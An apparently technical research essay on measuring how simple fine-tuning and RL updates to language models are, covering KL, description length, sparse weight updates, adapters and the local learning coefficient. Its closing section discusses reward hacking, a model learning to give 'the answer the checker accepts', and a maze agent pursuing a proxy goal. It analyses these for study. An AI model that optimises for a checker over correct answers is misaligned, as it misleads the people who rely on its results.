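
**Activation distances** compare the numbers inside the two networks as they process the same input. They can detect changes that have not yet affected the output, but also changes that never will. For example, rotating an attention head changes its internal vectors but not the network's output.

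Some activation measures avoid this problem by comparing which inputs have similar internal vectors, because a rotation preserves those similarities. Shenfeld and colleagues applied one such measure to random Wikipedia paragraphs. For models with similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the base model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, where 1 means identical. In the toy task, however, plain activation distances predicted forgetting much worse than KL did, and their relation to forgetting differed between training methods.

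All of these comparisons with the base model are limited because two tuned models can be equally far from it and still behave differently. *The Path Not Taken* used the KL from the base model to judge whether a masked run was following full training. Similar KL curves show that both runs moved about as far, but one could have changed how the model reasons and the other how it formats its answers. To find out, we would have to measure the KL between the two tuned models.

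*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) compares models trained with a full low-rank adapter to models in which only a small part of the parameters could change, reporting KL and the overlap between their 25 most likely tokens. When the trainable parameters were carefully selected, the tuned model ended closer to the fully trained model than to the base model, but training had produced a new solution instead of reproducing the full adapter's behaviour. When they were selected at random, the tuned model stayed close to the base model.

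## Measuring how simple a behavioural change is

A natural measure of a behavioural change's simplicity is the length of its shortest description, given the base model. No method can compute this length exactly, but the length of any description that works is an upper limit. KL divergence does not measure simplicity.

### A large simple change and a small complicated one

Suppose fine-tuning makes a model answer every question in French, and the base model answered English questions in French one time in 1,000. The closest behaviour that always uses French is −log(1/1000) ≈ 6.9 nats away from the base model, which is a large shift on every prompt. Yet the instruction "Always answer in French" is 23 characters long, or 184 bits in ordinary text encoding.

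Now suppose that fine-tuning instead corrects 1,000 unrelated birth years. Users ask about a million people equally often, and each correction shifts the answer about one person by 6.9 nats. The update affects only one prompt in 1,000. The description must specify which 1,000 of the million people have new birth years, which takes about 11,400 bits, and which of 100 plausible years is correct for each, which takes another 6,600.

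| Change | Average KL | Length of description |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer in French | 6.9 nats | 184 bits |
| Correct 1,000 birth years | 0.0069 nats | about 18,000 bits |

The second change is a thousand times smaller, but its description is about a hundred times longer. If the corrections follow no pattern, a much shorter description rarely exists. There are about 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of corrections but fewer than 2¹⁷⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 17,990 bits, so fewer than one set in 1,000 has a description that saves more than 10 bits.

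### Description length given the base model

To make this exact, let P be a computer program that can read the base model's weights θ⁰, and write P(θ⁰) for the model it produces. The description length of a tuned model π is

L(ε) = the length of the shortest P for which E[KL(π || P(θ⁰))] ≤ ε.

The average runs over a chosen set of prompts, and ε is the error we accept. A behavioural change is functionally simple if L(ε) is small. Like KL, L(ε) stays the same if someone rewrites the tuned model's weights without changing the function it computes.

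Most published limits are for matching a tuned model's score, which is easier than reproducing the model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on that task. (The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a language model learns nearly everything in pretraining, and that later training mainly brings it out.) A program that reproduces a tuned model also reproduces its score, so matching the score never needs a longer program than reproducing the model.

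### The cost of listing the changed weights

An update is itself a description of the change, since anyone with the base model can add it and obtain the tuned model. A sparse update can be stored as a list of the changed weights and their new values. If k of n weights changed, the number of bits needed to say which ones is about

n × H(k/n), where H(p) = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the average cost per weight of recording "changed" or "unchanged" when a share p changed.

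| Update | H(k/n) | Cost of the positions alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of 7 billion weights changed | 0.72 | about 630 MB |
| 94% of 7 billion weights changed | 0.33 | about 290 MB |
| 0.01% of 8 billion weights changed | 0.0015 | about 1.5 MB |

The first row resembles a typical RL update and the second a dense SFT update. The SFT update takes fewer bits for the positions, because only the few unchanged weights need to be listed, but more for the new values. If every changed weight moved by exactly one bf16 spacing, one bit could record its direction, and the totals would be about 810 MB for RL and 1.1 GB for SFT. By this measure, an update with 80% sparsity is only about a quarter shorter than one with 6%.

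The third row uses the share that *Do We Need Adam?* reports for RL with SGD. This gives a much smaller size, 1.5 MB, although the SGD-trained model scored about the same as one trained with AdamW.

These figures are upper limits. The base weights help predict which weights changed, because small weights cross the rounding threshold more easily. If weights and net movements are both normally distributed and independent, knowing the base weights reduces the space needed to encode the positions in the first row from 0.72 to about 0.36 bits per weight, or about 320 MB.

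The training recipe can be a much shorter description. A program containing the training code, prompts, random seed and rewards can recreate the tuned weights from the base model, provided that the computer's arithmetic is repeatable. It doesn't need to store the model's responses because it can sample them again. In the MATH run by Thinking Machines, the rewards took up at most 320,000 bits, or 40 KB. If the 10,000 problems average 100 tokens and compress to one bit per token, their text adds 125 KB. Excluding the code, the description is then thousands of times shorter than a 630 MB list of positions. The program also reproduces every output of the tuned model, including untested ones.

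The same applies to SFT. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate their GSM8K training data at about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or 4 MB. A program that contains the data and repeats the training is only slightly larger than the data, even if training changes every weight in the model.

### Short programs that reach a high score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that adapt three open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion). Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and others contained the weights of a low-rank adapter. A program's length included its code and data but not standard software libraries. The researchers then plotted the best score they reached at each length.

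The three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits raised the largest model to 72.2%, and one of 1.2 million bits, about the size of one photograph, raised it to 78.4%. Much longer programs hardly improved on that. For English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight model's BLEU score, which measures similarity to reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. The shortest good programs were prompts, those of medium length contained training examples, and the longest contained adapter weights.

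The upper limit was high for SmolLM3 on GSM8K, where it reached its best score only at about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, the size of a complete set of 16-bit weights. The true minimum is probably far smaller, because instructions for repeating the training would usually take fewer bits than the resulting weights.

The researchers also repeated the measurement on models after post-training, the later stages of training that include SFT and RL. The pretrained 7-billion-weight model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits barely improved the score. Post-training had moved information into the weights, so the program no longer had to supply it. Part of this effect may arise because both models' post-training data included the GSM8K training set.

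These experiments checked accuracy in arithmetic, similarity to reference translations and compliance with instructions. A 4,358-bit program could match a fine-tuned model's accuracy but lose its tone, refusals or ability in other subjects, and the result would be the same.

### Training in a random subspace

An older approach limits the number of directions in which the weights can move. Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea, and Aghajanyan and colleagues applied it to language models in a paper first released in 2020. Training adjusts a short list z of d numbers and computes the weights as

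θ = θ⁰ + Mz,

where M is a fixed random matrix with one row per weight and d columns. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches a chosen level of performance.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports that Aghajanyan and colleagues needed only 200 numbers to bring RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights, to 90% of full fine-tuning performance on one task. In a 16-bit format, these take 3,200 bits, and a random seed is enough to regenerate M. Morris and colleagues later developed the same idea with their 13-parameter adapters.

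A small version can meet the 90% criterion with less than 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning scores 90% on a task with two possible answers, the target is 81%. Guessing gives 50%, so the small version needs only about three quarters of the gain over guessing. The test also covers only one task, so the intrinsic dimension does not show whether the two models agree on anything else.

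Intrinsic dimension depends partly on how the network is parameterized. If we multiply some rows of the weights by 100 and divide others to compensate, the same random numbers in M produce very different changes in the function, and the dimension needed may change. Rotating the weights doesn't cause this problem, because a random subspace is still random after a rotation.

### Compressing or dropping parts of a finished update

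Researchers can also train a model normally and then measure how much of the update they can discard. BitDelta, published by Liu and colleagues in 2024, keeps only the sign of each entry in a matrix's update and one magnitude for the whole matrix. If the entries are normally distributed, this loses about 36% of the update's squared norm. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that the compressed updates took about one bit per weight and that the compression had minimal effect on performance in the tasks tested.

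One bit per weight is still a loose upper limit. For SmolLM3 it is 3 × 10⁹ bits, a hundred times the size of the GSM8K training data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that such results understate the information that fine-tuning adds, but their own comparison implies that the results overstate it. A sparse RL update also needs about one bit per weight before any compression. If 20% of the weights change by one spacing each, recording their positions and directions takes 0.92 bits per weight.

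DARE ("drop and rescale") sets each entry of the update to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, so that the update keeps its original value on average. A seed determines which entries are dropped, so their positions don't need to be listed.

Whether dropping entries harms the model depends on how their effects combine. Suppose 4,096 entries each contribute c to one output of a layer, and we drop 90% of them.

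- If the contributions all have the same sign, they total 4,096c, and dropping adds random error of about 192c, or 5%.
- If their signs are random, they typically total about 64c, and the same error of 192c is three times as large as the original effect.

Dropping therefore preserves effects that many entries produce together, but can destroy effects that depend on a delicate balance or on a few entries. A test score would barely change if the model lost a behaviour that one prompt in 100,000 triggers. A good score after dropping 90% of the update shows that the tested skill did not need the exact update, but does not show whether the rest of the change in behaviour survived.

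### Replacing an update with one added vector

Instead of changing any weights, we can add a fixed vector v to the model's internal state at one layer, for every token:

h′ = h + v.

In a model of width 4,096, v takes 65,536 bits in bf16, or 8 KB. If v reproduces what fine-tuning did, the change has a description length of at most 8 KB.

A careful test would choose the vector v to minimise the KL from the tuned model on one set of prompts, then measure the remaining KL on other prompts. If the tuned model is 2 nats from its base but only 0.1 nats from the base with v added, then v accounts for most of the change on those prompts. If the remaining KL is 1.5 nats but the test scores match, adding v produces the same score through different outputs.

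A single vector suits changes that apply everywhere, such as a preference for longer answers. It is less suited to a model that uses French only for legal questions, because v is also added when the user asks for a recipe, and later layers would have to cancel its effect. The most informative test prompts are therefore those unlike the ones used to choose v. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried prompts, fine-tuning and adapters but not added vectors, so their curves do not show how this method would compare.

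### Simplicity as weight volume

All of these methods search for a particular short description. Another approach asks how many settings of the weights compute a given function. The rule that assigns a function to every setting is called the parameter-function map. If we draw the weights at random, some functions come up far more often than others. The probability of a function f is

P(f) = the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f.

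This probability gives a description length if a sender and a receiver share an endless list of random weight settings. The sender finds the first setting that computes f and sends its position in the list. This takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so functions that fill more of weight space have shorter descriptions. The length is a property of the function rather than of any one weight setting, because P(f) counts every setting that computes f.

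Zhang, Reid and colleagues measured P(f) in a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. In 100 million random draws, some functions came up often enough for the researchers to estimate their probabilities, and the most common ones gave the same output for every combination of inputs. If all the functions were equally likely, that many draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The researchers also cite evidence that, among the functions that fit the training data, SGD tends to find each one in rough proportion to its P(f).

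For fine-tuning, we would have to centre the random settings on the base model's weights. A tuned behaviour would then be simple if a large share of nearby settings produced it. Direct sampling cannot measure this share in practice, because with 100 million draws we would expect to find only functions with descriptions of up to about 27 bits, and even "Always answer in French" takes 184 bits. Zhang, Reid and colleagues ran experiments on this small system and on image classification, but not on language models.

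### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same function, offers a measure of volume that researchers can estimate locally. Take a trained network and consider all nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region falls roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. The leading part of the description length is λ log₂(1/ε), so halving the accepted error adds about λ bits. If the data determine all d weights in the ordinary way, λ = d/2. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes simplicity in this theory as a smaller λ rather than fewer parameters.

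Suppose the target for the toy network a × b × x is 6x. Settings with low loss then form a thin strip around the curve ab = 6. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

Unlike the count of changed weights, the LLC stays the same under smooth, reversible changes of the weights' coordinates. For example, measuring a in units ten times smaller makes the strip's area ten times larger for every ε, which changes the constant c but not the exponent. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the general proof to Lau and colleagues.

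However, the LLC depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Consider a network with three weights and two outputs, a × b × x and a × c × x. It outputs zero everywhere if a = 0, or if a = 1 and b = c = 0. In the first case, only a has to keep its value for the output to stay zero, so λ = 1/2. In the second case, both b and c do, so λ = 1. No smooth, reversible change of coordinates near these points turns one case into the other.

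### What researchers have computed for language models

To estimate the LLC of a large network, researchers draw many weight settings near the trained one and measure how much the loss rises on average. Urdshals and colleagues did this at many points during the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They also rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer values until its loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated LLC needed more values to keep the loss increase below 0.5. This relation was close to linear over a large part of training, with an R² of 0.98 after the researchers excluded some checkpoints.

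This supports the idea that the LLC tracks how far a model can be compressed, but the evidence concerns whole pretrained models, not the changes that fine-tuning makes to them. Urdshals and colleagues also caution that their estimates depend on the sampling method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) raises a more serious doubt. At its usual settings, the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the loss it recorded came from well outside the region the theory describes. When the settings were tight enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected little except the sampler's starting assumptions.

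Even a sampler that stays close enough loses some of the theory's invariance. When the loss is approximately quadratic, the estimate is

½ × Σᵢ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the curvature in direction i, r is the typical distance of the draws, and τ sets how strongly they favour low loss. A direction counts for about one half if its curvature is well above 1/(τr²) and for almost nothing if it is well below. Rescaling one row of a matrix can move a direction across that threshold. The exact LLC would not change, but the estimate could.

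*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) is the closest work to fine-tuning. Ferry, Monod and Yano fine-tuned the base version of RoBERTa to judge how similar two sentences are, using 512 sentence pairs and a rank-8 adapter on one attention matrix at a time. Each adapter has 12,288 trainable numbers, and the standard formula for a low-rank model gives a learning coefficient of 6,112. The estimated coefficients were all below 256 and varied strongly from layer to layer. Adapters with the same rank and number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in complexity.

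The limit of 256 comes partly from the data, since 512 examples can determine at most 512 directions and each direction counts for one half. The experiment also replaced the network with a linear approximation around the pretrained weights. When Ferry and colleagues checked that approximation on a small task with rotated digits, its error grew during training until it was about as large as the change itself.

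Researchers have applied related methods to larger models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies reward models, which score responses for RL, by estimating how changes in the training data would affect them. None of these studies reports an LLC for a language model before and after RL, so they do not show whether the sparse updates in the published counts are simpler than dense ones.

### From sparse updates to simple objectives

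Sparse RL updates might seem to show that RL teaches models simple objectives. An objective here means what a model's behaviour tends to bring about, in new situations as well as in training. The argument needs four premises:

1. RL changes few weights.
2. An update that changes few weights has a short description.
3. If the update has a short description, so does the change in behaviour.
4. If the change in behaviour has a short description, the objective is simple.

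In many models stored in bf16, fine-tuning changes few of the stored weights, but it changes nearly all the 32-bit weights. At the usual levels of sparsity, even the bf16 update takes a lot of space to describe, because the positions of the changed weights alone can take 630 MB. A short recipe for producing the same update may exist, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) updates have short recipes too, so sparsity doesn't explain the short description.

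Premise 3 holds because anyone with the base model and a description of the update can reconstruct the tuned model. Premise 4 fails because the description is short only for someone who has the base model. For example, "Do what Napoleon would have done" is a short instruction for a model trained on a great deal of text about Napoleon, but describing the same objective to someone who has never heard of him would take an enormous amount of text.

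A better argument, which doesn't rely on sparsity, is that RL added little information to a capable base model. A reward of 1 or 0 supplies at most one bit per response. Training 13 numbers in one model recovered much of the gain from full fine-tuning, and a few thousand bits were enough for a large gain on GSM8K. Because the recipe argument covers the whole tuned model and not only its scores, the conclusion is fairly secure for short runs with simple rewards.

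But a small amount of information can select among many objectives. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024, and 200 bits can pick out one of more than 10⁶⁰. At eight bits per character, the instruction "Give the correct answer" takes 184 bits and "Give the answer the checker accepts" takes 280, and a base model could follow either one. If the checker never makes a mistake in training, both objectives earn the same reward on every problem. The rewards then contain no information about which objective the model has learned, however many responses they cover.

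In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which two objectives, reaching a piece of cheese and reaching a corner, can be told apart. A simulated mouse moves through a grid and earns a reward for reaching the cheese. Earlier work had found that if the cheese is always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse learns to go to the corner and keeps doing so when the cheese is elsewhere.

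Elliott and colleagues put the cheese in the corner in some episodes and at random places in the rest. The mouse typically began by moving up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. The estimated LLC rose at each transition, so the simpler policies came first.

Their theory extends the LLC to an idealised, Bayesian form of RL and predicts when such a switch should happen. Let δG be the reward that the simpler policy gives up compared with the better one, and δλ the difference between their LLCs. The switch comes after about n episodes, where

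n / log n = δλ / δG.

If the cheese is always in the corner, going to the corner gives up no reward, so δG = 0 and no amount of training produces a switch. A preference for simple policies would then favour the wrong objective.

Elliott and colleagues tested only this small grid, and the theory does not apply directly to the gradient methods that developers use. In a language model, which objective is simpler also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. To find out which objective RL has selected, researchers need prompts where the objectives lead to different answers, such as problems whose checker accepts a wrong solution.
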